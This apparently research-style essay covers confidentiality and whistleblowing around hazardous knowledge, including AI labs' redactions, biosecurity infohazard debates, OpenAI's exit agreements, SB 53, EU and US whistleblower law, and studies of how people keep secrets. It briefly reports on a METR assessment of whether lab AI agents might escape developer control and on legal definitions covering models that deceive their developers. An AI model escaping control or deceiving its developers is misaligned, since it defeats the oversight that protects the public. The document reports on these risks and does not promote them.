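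Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. Details of which methods speed up AI research are capability insights, and publishing them could give every competitor the acceleration that worried METR. But these details are also worth a great deal of money, so outsiders cannot tell which redactions Anthropic would have made if it had no competitors. Anthropic also has less reason to withhold them from a parliamentary committee, which does not build AI, although a committee could leak them. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the evidence under the same terms and report whether it agreed with METR. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but wants Congress to demand the full version.

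The subject of the assessment probably affected how much the companies withheld. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. Except where METR noted otherwise, none of the companies had withheld anything important to its conclusions. A company can often show that an agent misbehaved without revealing how it trained the agent, but it is much harder to explain why research is speeding up without revealing which methods work.

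### The complaint from biosecurity

People who work on biological risks face the same difficulty with fewer written rules. The most direct complaint comes from *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. Its author, whose research had funding from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted caution to be improved rather than reduced.

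She argues that reticence leads to more reticence. Senior people disagree about what is hazardous, so newcomers cannot learn the standard by watching them. Asking whether an idea is too dangerous to mention may require mentioning it, and a senior colleague who explains the answer may spread the hazard further. The safest course for a beginner is to say nothing, which leaves the next beginner with even less to learn from. According to the post, Open Philanthropy controlled nearly all efforts to bring people into this community, and its staff were few, busy and especially cautious.

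Newcomers therefore defer to views they cannot examine. A researcher quoted in the post describes a "gospel" of approved projects, so people entering the field choose between protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light and rarely consider anything else. Others never enter the field. One commenter had avoided research that might be more valuable because it would have meant deciding what to keep secret. Another pointed out that junior people who cannot show their work have trouble proving their ability. Asking for discretion in this way may lose the field careful people as well as careless ones.

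The third part of the complaint is that outsiders cannot check the field's claims. The post gives the example of stockpiling powered respirators for 1% of the world's population. This would cost $40 billion at $500 each, and replacing them every five years or so would cost about $8 billion a year, before storage. A government would want to know what kind of attack could justify the expense, and the people recommending it may feel unable to say. A professor sympathetic to the movement reportedly could not understand how its members expected to solve a problem they could not discuss. The post also mentions a growing backlash, but when a reader asked for examples, the biosecurity specialist Tessa Alexanian offered links that she described as suspicion or criticism rather than backlash.

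Some experienced people agree. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects the views of 11 biosecurity experts, all at least in mid-career. One found when starting out that the problem was surprisingly hard to define because nobody would describe it. Another thought excessive care now causes much bigger problems than carelessness, and that a few people had gained great influence through secrets nobody else could assess. This expert had seen some of them make too many mistakes on other subjects to trust them that much on this one, but still kept their secrets to be cooperative. A third pointed out that governments will not tell the companies that screen DNA orders about every sequence they consider dangerous, even though those companies are supposed to stop orders for dangerous sequences.

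### A manual, a hotline and the case for restraint

The post proposes a manual explaining what counts as hazardous, a hotline for newcomers' questions, and a moderated forum for vetted people. Bakerlee and Alexanian had already written guidance like the proposed manual. Alexanian explained in the comments that they wrote it for reading groups and beginners, partly because they kept repeating the same advice. The post's author replied that the guidance did not cover blogs, tweets, shared documents or conversations with chatbots.

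Alexanian also described several objections. Some people think that even a guide to caution advertises that dangerous ideas exist, others think it encourages too much deference, and still others want formal policies instead of advice about personal conversations. A hotline would handle unusual cases better than a manual, but whoever answered it would collect many dangerous ideas and impose one person's standard on every caller. If two or three people shared the job, they could at least notice when they disagreed.

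Defenders of restraint reply that openness can create the threat it is meant to prevent. One commenter argued that rumours about other countries' weapons had led states to start biological programmes, so preventing such rumours could be immensely valuable. An expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours similarly noted that in the early 1940s, the fact that an atomic bomb was possible was among the most closely guarded secrets. This expert favours telling the people who can act and avoiding broad public discussion. Another expert asks whether sharing is necessary to inspire action, whether the recipient has the power to act, and whether the recipient can be discreet. If any answer is no, this expert thinks hard before speaking and often consults colleagues.

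On policy, defenders can point to a commenter's observation that the risk of natural pandemics or laboratory accidents is enough to justify most precautions, so advocates seldom need to describe a deliberate attack. This works for a modest stock of ordinary masks, but less well for an expensive measure whose real purpose is to protect people from an engineered disease. An official who later learns that purpose may feel misled.

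Some problems blamed on secrecy have other causes. The head of biosecurity grants at Effective Giving, a philanthropic adviser, wrote that the organisation could share much more without coming close to hazardous information, but was held back by the time required, its relationships with donors and concern for its public image. The field could start with non-hazardous material, such as ordinary comparisons of strategies, which it can publish without first settling the argument about al-Qaeda.

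### What these policies are evidence of

A written policy shows what an organisation intended, but seldom whether people follow it. Conjecture planned to review its policy every quarter and ask employees what had gone wrong. Figures from such reviews would be better evidence of what people do than the policy itself, particularly the number of projects that began as secret and later became public, and the number of mistakes that staff reported. A low number of reported mistakes could mean that staff were careful or that they were afraid to admit anything.

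Staff accounts like those about DeepMind come closer to describing actual practice, though frustrated researchers have more reason than contented ones to talk to journalists. Anthropic's redactions are stronger evidence because the company acted on its stated reason in a public document. They show that it will withhold information when doing so also serves its commercial interests. A better test of its commitment would be a case where secrecy cost the company money, or where it published a safety finding that helped a competitor.

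## Contracts and laws: what staff may disclose, and to whom

An employee who ignores a lab's publication policy may lose their job, but one who breaks a contract may also face a lawsuit. One such contract, a confidentiality agreement, forbids revealing an employer's non-public information, even if it is flattering, such as an unreleased model's high test scores. Another, a non-disparagement agreement, forbids criticizing the employer, even on the basis of public facts, so a researcher would breach it by calling the employer's published safety report shoddy.

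### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to build advanced AI responsibly. The company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement. According to his statement, which thezvi reproduces, it was clear that he would lose his vested equity (the stake he had already earned) if he did not sign within 60 days. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity's value at nearly $2 million. He refused to sign. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and he kept the equity.

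OpenAI then emailed former staff. It released some of them from their promise not to criticise the company, but told others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker because a company can change its intentions. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked there in 2017, found that his email let him criticise OpenAI but not reveal that he had ever promised otherwise, so he asked for permission before telling anyone about the promise. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees, was confident that OpenAI had released most people.

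The company also dropped a clause from the agreements that staff signed on joining. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, said the clause had put people's vested equity at risk if OpenAI fired them for cause, which included breaching confidentiality. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remained, and they may restrict staff more than the non-disparagement clause did. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, pointed out that they cover any criticism based on what someone saw inside a lab, so a non-disparagement clause extends the restriction only to criticism based on public information.

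Barnes had signed the exit agreement. She did not recall worrying about money, but she wanted "a reputation for abiding by things I signed" so that labs would trust her with secrets. Her job depended on that trust. An outside evaluator known for discretion can therefore see more of a lab's problems but may feel less free to talk about them.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

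1. Companies will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested money because of such criticism.
2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

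The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers they feared involved no illegal act. Hilton gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary set of safety commitments. If the company gave a team too little time for the promised tests, the team could complain only to the company. Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, argued that safety regulation would widen the right to report, because employees could then report violations of it.

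The fourth principle caused most of the argument. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the principle would let safety staff disclose whatever they liked on their own judgement, and warned that disclosing a lab's secrets could be dangerous however good the motive. He would have accepted a narrower request for freedom to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers might later expose what they had heard. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues invited her to discuss launches, even though they knew she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

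Achiam overstated what the letter asked for. Its signatories agreed to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and to use an internal or official process first, once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public, and each employee would have had to judge whether the process was adequate. The most alarmed person would then decide for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse. thezvi supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He preferred that people break confidentiality only in an extreme case and accept the consequences. That would deter frivolous leaks, but it would also deter people who were only fairly sure of a danger and could not afford to lose their jobs.

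### California's SB 53

California has since given some AI staff a right to report dangers that break no law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing staff for protected reports or using contracts to prevent them. It gives the strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include an injury caused by losing control of a model. The part of the definition given in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

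According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, covered employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They need "reasonable cause" to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

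This threshold excludes some serious harms. If a medical chatbot seemed likely to kill one patient in each of a hundred hospitals, a warning about those deaths would not qualify as a report of catastrophic risk, because they would be separate incidents.

Other employees have less protection. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that anyone whose contract is under California law can report a violation of the Act, but only covered employees can report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. It also finds it unclear who counts as a covered employee. An engineer who works on making models faster and discovers a danger by chance may not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower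 Protections* called the definition of "covered employee" unprecedented.

The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* sets a lower standard for these reports, requiring only that the employee believe "in good faith" that the danger exists. Lessig, quoted in Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*, thinks the good-faith standard should apply to every report because it is simpler. Good faith depends only on whether the employee was honest, while "reasonable cause" also depends on whether the evidence was good enough. The stricter test gives staff a reason to check a surprising result before reporting it outside the company. It may also deter someone from reporting if they have seen only part of the evidence because the company restricts access to the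 rest.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is scheduled to extend the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive covers far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, trainees, former staff and job applicants who learn something during recruitment. It takes effect through each member country's law, so an employee in California would have difficulty relying on it against an American employer.

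A person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach, including one that is very likely to happen. They don't have to predict a number of deaths. A danger that breaks no rule is not enough, but the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a grave danger may be breaking the law.

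The directive protects reports made inside the company or to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Unlike SB 53 and the American bill, the directive also protects some public disclosures. People may go public if they have reported to an authority and it has not acted in time, normally within three months. They may do so at once if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent or manifest danger, or the authorities would probably not deal with the breach.

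### The American bill

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. A year later, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed the referral as the last action. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The whistleblower protections had not become law by early December.

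Grassley's bill would cover current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to act. They would have to reasonably believe that someone had broken federal law or had failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The medical chatbot could qualify as such a danger. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has long used this standard for government employees, but that most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegal acts.

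The bill would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's defences was such a warning. An employee who won a case could get their job back and receive double the pay they lost, and no contract could waive these rights.

Proving retaliation is hard, because an employer can nearly always point to another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objection to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Under SB 53, once an employee has shown that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The federal bill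 borrows a similar rule from aviation law. Such a rule helps employees because the company has to produce records that dismissed employees seldom have.

### Former staff before the New York City Council

On 5 October 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, testified about AI before the full New York City Council, in a hearing that CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* called rare. He said humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports his complaint that AI companies move fast, break things and fix them later. He also said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully, according to Stan's *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (2026).

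None of this would help a rival build a better model. But the remark about checking code is an observation from inside the labs, and a broadly worded confidentiality agreement could cover it. SB 53 does not include a city council among the recipients it names. Coxon testified voluntarily, whereas Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena, a legal order to give evidence. An employer would find it harder to punish compelled testimony. Turner said he sent Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures to try to stop a deal with the Pentagon, and that the company signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals.

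The council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited other current and former staff to come forward publicly or in confidence (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). One proposal before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. That could compensate people who risk as much as Kokotajlo did, but they would get nothing for warning about a danger that is still legal.

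### A researcher who doubts her lab's safety claims

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests whether her lab's new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The lab has told the public that its safeguards reliably block such help. Her tests suggest that the safeguards often fail, and she thinks this could lead to an attack that kills hundreds of people. The table shows which reports the three sets of rules would protect, assuming her evidence is good enough. The EU column applies to a colleague doing the same work in Paris.

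| Whom she tells | California's SB 53 | EU rules, for a breach of the AI Act | US bill, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| The board | Probably protected | Protected | Probably protected |
| A regulator | Protected, if it is the Attorney General or a federal authority | Protected | Protected |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Protected only if the company uses it to receive reports | Not protected |
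| A journalist | Not protected | Protected in limited circumstances | Not protected |

Her manager is the natural person to tell first, because there may be an innocent explanation, such as a test on an out-of-date version of the model. She is a covered employee because assessing this kind of risk is her job. She should keep a record of what she reported and when, in case the company later punishes her and gives another reason for it.

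If her manager does nothing, she can go to the board, as Aschenbrenner did. SB 53 protects reports to "a person with authority over" the employee, and a court would probably include directors, though the text does not name them. The anonymous channel is safer. Large developers must share reports from it with their directors at least every quarter, except any director accused in the report. The directors may therefore not see her report for up to three months, which is a long wait if the model is already on sale.

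She does not have to try either of these before writing to the Attorney General. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable mistakes made in good faith. If the lab knows that its safeguards fail, its public claim may be illegal. Even a colleague who is not a covered employee could then report the claim under California's general whistleblower law, which still applies, according to FindLaw. Neither of them needs to include the model's dangerous answers, because the Attorney General could tell what to ask for from the failure rate, the test conditions and the lab's public statement.

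An outside evaluator would probably understand her results better than a state lawyer would, but none of these American rules protects her for approaching an evaluator. She needs the lab's permission. If the lab has hired METR to examine this model and told her to answer its questions, she can explain the failures. The scope of that permission should be in writing, because OpenAI dismissed Korbak after objecting to how he communicated with METR. The Right to Warn signatories wanted independent experts to be able to receive concerns, and American lawmakers have left out this part of their request most clearly.

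Telling a journalist could bring the fastest response from the lab, but it carries the most risk for her and possibly for the public. The lab could dismiss her and sue for breach of contract. A report that the safeguards fail might also lead people to look for the failure before anyone has fixed it. Her colleague in Paris would have a defence if the danger was imminent or the authorities had failed to act. In San Francisco, she could resign and say publicly, without revealing her results, that she no longer trusts the lab's safety claims, provided she has not signed a non-disparagement agreement. She could also consult a lawyer first. A 2016 federal law allows people to reveal trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected violation of the law.

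### Whether a test could screen out people who would report danger

A lab could misuse a test of discretion to avoid hiring people like her. The crudest version would ask applicants whether they would ever share confidential information without permission, and reject anyone who said yes. Suppose that, of 100 applicants, 20 would do so only to report a grave danger, and ten others are careless with secrets. The 20 have thought about the question and honestly answer yes. Five of the careless applicants also admit that they would, while the other five sincerely believe they are discreet and answer no. The test would reject 25 people, including all 20 who would share secrets only to report a grave danger, the people the public most needs inside a lab.

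Such a test could leave a whole team unwilling to report a danger. In a hypothetical team of ten people who know of a danger, if each has a 20% chance of being willing to report it, the chance that at least one will is 89%. If screening cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one will falls to 18%. A lab could therefore come to look trustworthy because it hired people who would never report its dangers.

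The American rules do little to prevent this. SB 53 protects employees, and Grassley's bill protects current and former employees and contractors, but neither mentions job applicants. A lab would break California law by firing someone for writing to the Attorney General, but a decision not to hire someone who seemed likely to write would be much harder to challenge.

Rules about who may receive information reduce the conflict because they let staff report a danger without spreading the information more widely. A mistaken report to a regulator may lead to an unnecessary investigation of the company, but it does not give rivals a capability insight unless the regulator leaks it. A mistaken newspaper story can both prompt an investigation and inform rivals, and nobody can withdraw it. An applicant can therefore be discreet and still be willing to use a protected route, and a fair test would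 count that willingness in their favour. An employer could present the researcher's problem and ask whom the applicant would tell, in what order, and what they would leave out. Applicants should score badly if they would post the model's answers online or drop the matter after the manager ignored it.

The conflict remains when every protected route has failed. An applicant who says they would then go to a journalist may be reckless, or may be the only person willing to prevent a disaster, and an assessor cannot tell which from the answer alone. Employers have an interest in treating all such applicants as reckless, so someone outside the company should review how it scores that part of the test. Staff would also face this choice less often if employers gave them written permission to take safety concerns to a named outside evaluator.

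## Surveys and observation: how often people keep confidences

Applicants who say what they would do with a secret are predicting their own behaviour. Researchers have asked working scientists for similar predictions and for accounts of what they have already withheld. Other researchers have listened to conversations at work, or asked people what they did with secrets they learned from friends.

### Scientists who fall short of their own standard

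In the newest survey, *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) questioned biologists at one prestigious American university whose work involves altering DNA or RNA in living things. They asked about three risks: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of a lab's materials, and the release of information that helps someone do harm. They emailed 347 people in early 2022 and received 183 replies, but discarded 56 from people who had rushed or failed an attention check. To keep the survey short, they asked each person about only one subject, so just 33 people received the main questions about releasing information.

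Of these, 93% at least slightly agreed that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider the risk, a higher share than for accidents or misuse. Only 7% had attended training focused on it, compared with 70% for accidents.

Greene and colleagues compared how often people considered the risk with how often they thought a typical scientist in their field should. Four of six faculty members met their own standard. Among students, postdoctoral researchers and staff, only four of 22 did, and the most common answer was that they had never considered the risk.

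These numbers are too small for the exact shares to mean much. The shortfall may also be partly reasonable, because most participants thought that carelessness in their own lab could do little or no harm, and people whose work is safer than average can reasonably think about the danger less often. But people can judge their work harmless only after considering what others might do with it, and many of the junior researchers said they had never considered this.

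### What life scientists say they have withheld

An older and much larger survey asked scientists what they had done. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) emailed it to 10,000 of the association's life scientists in 2007. *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (National Research Council, 2009) reports that 15% of those who answered the question (260 of 1,744) had changed their research because they feared someone might use it for bioterrorism.

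Journals could not see most of these changes. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* shows that 9% of respondents had limited their conversations about their research, 4% had decided against working with particular people and 4% had dropped an experiment. Only 2% had altered a manuscript, and 1% had decided not to submit one. From journal records alone, it would have seemed that biologists hardly ever hold anything back. The American Society for Microbiology had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dual-use problems, of which four were modified by their authors and two more went unpublished because their authors would not give full methods.

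Even specialists underestimated how many scientists privately took such precautions. At a 2008 biosecurity conference in Budapest, 43 of 59 people guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had taken any.

The 15% figure may still be too high. Only 1,570 people completed the survey and another 384 answered part of it, a response rate of 20% at most. The National Research Council's *Approach* warns that nobody knows how the others would have answered. Scientists who worry about misuse were probably more likely to reply, and 38% of respondents who thought their own research could be misused had made a change, compared with 11% of the rest. If nobody who left the question blank or ignored the survey had changed anything, the share among everyone with a working email address would be just under 3%.

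The survey also could not show whether people had withheld the right things. *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism* (2009) reports the committee chair's view that some of these scientists might be acting responsibly and others overreacting. The committee was disturbed that a few respondents expressed hostility towards foreign scientists. That hostility may explain some of the collaborations they avoided, and refusing to work with someone because of their nationality involves no judgement about the research or the person.

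Other respondents may have missed hazards in their own work. Eighty-two said their experiments fell into one of seven categories that a government advisory board had singled out for concern, yet 30% of them did not think their research could be misused. Some were probably right, since not every such experiment is dangerous.

Respondents mostly wanted to make these decisions themselves. While 87% thought lead researchers should be the first to assess their own work, only 21% supported restricting publication of findings, and the same share supported restricting private discussion of the details. If several teams have the same finding, leaving the decision to each lead researcher creates the conditions for the unilateralist's curse.

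Machine-learning researchers have also supported checks in principle. In September and October 2019, 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, answered a survey on AI governance. A strong majority thought that institutions should review research for possible harm before publication. This is weak evidence of what they would do with their own papers. A researcher can favour review because it would catch other people's mistakes, or because they expect it to approve nearly everything. Support for oversight also doesn't imply support for restrictions, since 57% of the life scientists wanted journals to have policies on dual-use papers but few wanted limits on publication. The 2019 survey also predates ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed since.

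### Overheard in the lift

Surveys capture only the breaches that people remember and are willing to admit. For *Elevator talk*, Ubel, Zell and colleagues (1995) instead sent four observers to ride the lifts of five American hospitals and listen to the staff. On 259 trips that offered a chance for conversation, the observers overheard 39 inappropriate comments, spread over 36 trips (14%). They counted a comment as inappropriate if it broke a patient's confidentiality, insulted patients or raised doubts about the quality of care. Breaches of confidentiality were the most common kind, with 18 comments, or about one for every 14 trips.

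Doctors took part in 15 of the 39 comments and nurses in ten. Ubel and colleagues did not report how many of each were in the lifts, so these figures cannot show which profession was more careless. They also cannot show whether anyone who overheard a comment knew the patient.

Hospital staff know that they must protect patients' privacy, and probably few of them meant to tell a stranger anything. The observers did not ask the speakers what they were thinking, but many speakers were probably discussing a patient with a colleague who was entitled to know, which would have been acceptable in an office. People can breach a confidence in such conversations by forgetting who else is in the room.

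### Retelling what friends confide

People also repeat what they hear in private. Rimé and Zech (2001), in *The Social Sharing of Emotion*, describe two studies by Christophe and Rimé (1997). In the first, students recalled a time someone told them about an emotional experience. In 85% of cases the listener was close to the speaker, yet 66% of listeners had repeated the story to someone else, and 53% had done so at least twice. In the second, participants recalled hearing about an event similar to one on a list of mild, moderate or intense experiences, and 78% had repeated it. Those who had heard about intense events did so most often.

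Listeners who repeat a story do not necessarily hide whose it is. In *Motives for Secondary Social Sharing of Emotions*, a later study of 256 people, participants recalled a time when they had passed on such an account. Seventy per cent had done so soon after hearing it, to several people and more than once, and they had also revealed whose story it was. The 70% does not show how often people repeat what they hear, because the researchers asked only about stories that people had repeated.

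People who hear a story secondhand often tell someone else. Rimé and Zech calculate that 50 to 60 members of a community could hear about one person's intense experience within hours. This is an extrapolation, and nobody followed a story through that many people, but it suggests why someone who tells "just one friend" may badly underestimate how many people will hear.

These studies concern emotional stories in general, and the students may not have promised to keep them quiet. The rate is lower when people regard the information as a secret. In *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People's Secrets*, Salerno and Slepian (2022) asked 150 people about 20 kinds of secret, from theft to planning a surprise. Participants had learned 2,064 secrets about people they knew and had revealed 620 of them (30%). Another 152 people answered the same questions about secrets that someone had personally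 confided in them, and had revealed 475 of 1,843 (26%). Salerno told ASU News (2022) that she had expected a much bigger drop.

The difference between 26% and the 66% or more in the earlier studies may mean that people take more care with something they recognise as secret. The studies used different people and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. But telling a colleague that something is confidential takes very little effort and removes one excuse for repeating it.

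### When people disapprove of the secret

Salerno and Slepian tested whether people reveal secrets to punish wrongdoing. In their first experiment, participants imagined a friend who disclosed a secret, expressed remorse and asked them not to tell anyone. Of those who imagined finding the secret immoral, 34% said they would tell at least one person, compared with 14% of those who imagined a secret that was important but not immoral.

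Further experiments supported the punishment explanation. People were more willing to reveal a misdeed if it was deliberate, or if nobody had already punished the person responsible. When the same information was not secret, people were still more likely to share it if it involved immoral behaviour, but mainly because it made good gossip.

The evidence from real secrets is less clear-cut. In the group that had learned secrets by any route, each extra point on a ten-point scale of wrongness raised the odds of revealing the secret by about 9%. A selection of that group's answers shows that other things clearly mattered too.

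| Secret | Average rating of how wrong it is, out of 10 | Share revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to someone | 6.5 | 46% |
| Hurting another person | 8.9 | 40% |
| Harming oneself physically | 6.9 | 40% |
| Being unhappy at work | 2.4 | 37% |
| Sexual infidelity | 8.5 | 31% |
| Cheating at work or school | 7.2 | 28% |
| Planning a surprise | 1.7 | 21% |
| Emotional infidelity | 6.7 | 18% |

People revealed unhappiness at work more often than sexual infidelity, although they saw almost nothing wrong with being unhappy at work. Perhaps the unhappiness seemed too minor to count as a secret. A lab employee may make the same mistake with a project's codename or a colleague's sudden move to another team, and a rival could learn something from either.

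Among confided secrets, disapproval had no significant overall effect on whether people revealed them. People who felt outrage and thought that revealing the secret would be a fair punishment were more likely to tell. After accounting for those feelings, however, people were less likely to reveal the secrets they considered most wrong, perhaps because they wanted to protect whoever had trusted them.

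An AI researcher who believes an employer is behaving recklessly could feel the same anger. If the punishment explanation applies to companies, a lab that openly admits a safety failure and deals with it should give staff less reason to leak. But these experiments tested a desire to punish, while an employee who warns outsiders may only want to prevent harm. Salerno and Slepian suggest that people may reveal a friend's self-harm to get them help, or reveal violence to protect a third person. Some of the 26% may have shown good judgement, so it would be wrong to treat the whole figure as a failure rate.

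In a series of studies, Hart and colleagues found that revealing a secret often made a person look bad, even to observers who called it the right thing to do (George Mason University, 2024). The research began with 332 posts about dilemmas over revealing someone else's secret, taken from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. An interviewer may likewise think worse of an applicant who describes a justified disclosure.

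### The gap between principle and practice

None of these studies asked people what they would do and then observed what the same people did. The clearest gap is between what people think is right and how they behave, as with the biologists who fell short of their own standard and the hospital staff who discussed patients in front of strangers.

People seem to answer more accurately when researchers ask what they would do instead of what they ought to do. In Salerno and Slepian's first experiment, about a quarter of participants overall said they would tell someone a friend's secret, which is close to the 26% of confided secrets that the later group said they had revealed. The match may be a coincidence, because the situations differed. Participants also had no reason to lie, since they were answering strangers online with no job at stake, whereas an applicant has a strong incentive to give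 the more flattering answer.

Reports of past behaviour have a different weakness, as they are likely to miss careless disclosures more often than deliberate ones. Someone who discussed a patient in a lift without noticing the visitor behind them will truthfully report no breaches. Observation has the opposite weakness. The four observers could count remarks in a lift but would never have learned that a biologist had quietly dropped an experiment.

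### From patients and friends to technical secrets

The hospital findings probably carry over best to talk between colleagues. Like hospital staff, lab staff discuss confidential work with people entitled to hear it in places where others can listen, such as cafés, trains and conferences. A stranger who overhears hospital staff can understand that a named patient has cancer, but most strangers would learn nothing from a remark about training methods. The risk is much greater if the listener works for a rival. Overheard remarks are therefore more dangerous for a lab whose staff spend their evenings among other AI researchers than for a lab in a town with no others.

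Retelling between friends is a poorer guide to how people treat most technical information. A change that makes training slightly cheaper is unlikely to upset anyone enough that they tell a partner that night, but an alarming test result might. The studies of emotional stories give some indirect support to Conjecture's guess that people are more likely to talk about frightening projects. They also suggest that relatives, partners and close friends would hear first, because people of all ages mostly share emotional experiences with them. If a partner works at another lab, an employee looking for comfort could give away a secret without either of them considering it a leak.

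A story also loses detail as people repeat it. This limits the spread of data hazards, since people are unlikely to recite a genetic sequence or a page of code in conversation. It does much less to contain idea hazards, which don't depend on such detail.

Lab staff might keep secrets better or worse than these participants did. Staff have signed contracts and could lose their jobs, which should make them more careful than someone who hears about a friend's affair. But they may feel less loyalty to a company than to a friend, and they hold its secrets for years and need to discuss them every day to do their work. There seems to be no public study that measures how often staff at frontier labs repeat confidential information, so any specific rate would be a guess.

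An employer most needs to know how breaches are spread among people, which even a reliable rate per secret would not show. The 149 participants who had received confided secrets held about 12 each. If every secret had the same 26% chance of getting out, 97% of people with 12 secrets would have revealed at least one. But the overall rate would also be 26% if about a quarter of people revealed everything and the rest revealed nothing. In the first case, an employer who rejected everyone who had ever repeated a confidence would have almost nobody left to hire, and would do better to change the conditions in which people talk. In the second, the employer could remove most of the risk by screening out the quarter who reveal secrets, if it had a test that could identify them.

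## Prediction studies: can discretion be assessed before someone is hired?

Governments were looking for a way to test people's discretion long before frontier AI labs existed. American officials decide whether millions of people may see classified information, and psychologists have spent decades trying to predict which applicants will steal from an employer or break its rules. This work mostly concerns spying, theft and misconduct, so it can only suggest how well a test of judgement about sharing information might work.

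### How American officials grant clearances

Adjudicators, the officials who decide on American security clearances, all apply the 13 guidelines in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. Under the "whole-person concept", adjudicators weigh the good and bad evidence about someone's life rather than adding up a score. They consider, among other things, how serious and how recent any misconduct was and whether it is likely to happen again. If they are still in doubt, they must refuse the clearance.

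Guideline K, on handling protected information, is the guideline closest to discretion. It covers classified material and company secrets, whether they are leaked deliberately or through negligence. Its warning signs include disclosing protected information to unauthorised people, such as others at a conference or seminar, and keeping protected files on an unapproved device. They also include trying to see information outside one's need-to-know (what one's task requires) and remaining careless after a manager has raised the problem.

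Adjudicators can excuse a breach if it happened long ago, if the training or instructions were poor, or if the person has responded well to correction. They can also excuse an accident that the person reported promptly, if there is no sign that the information got out and no pattern of similar lapses. Jasmine Wang's account of her dismissal from OpenAI describes that kind of accident, though an adjudicator would want to look into the company's claim that she broke its policies more than once.

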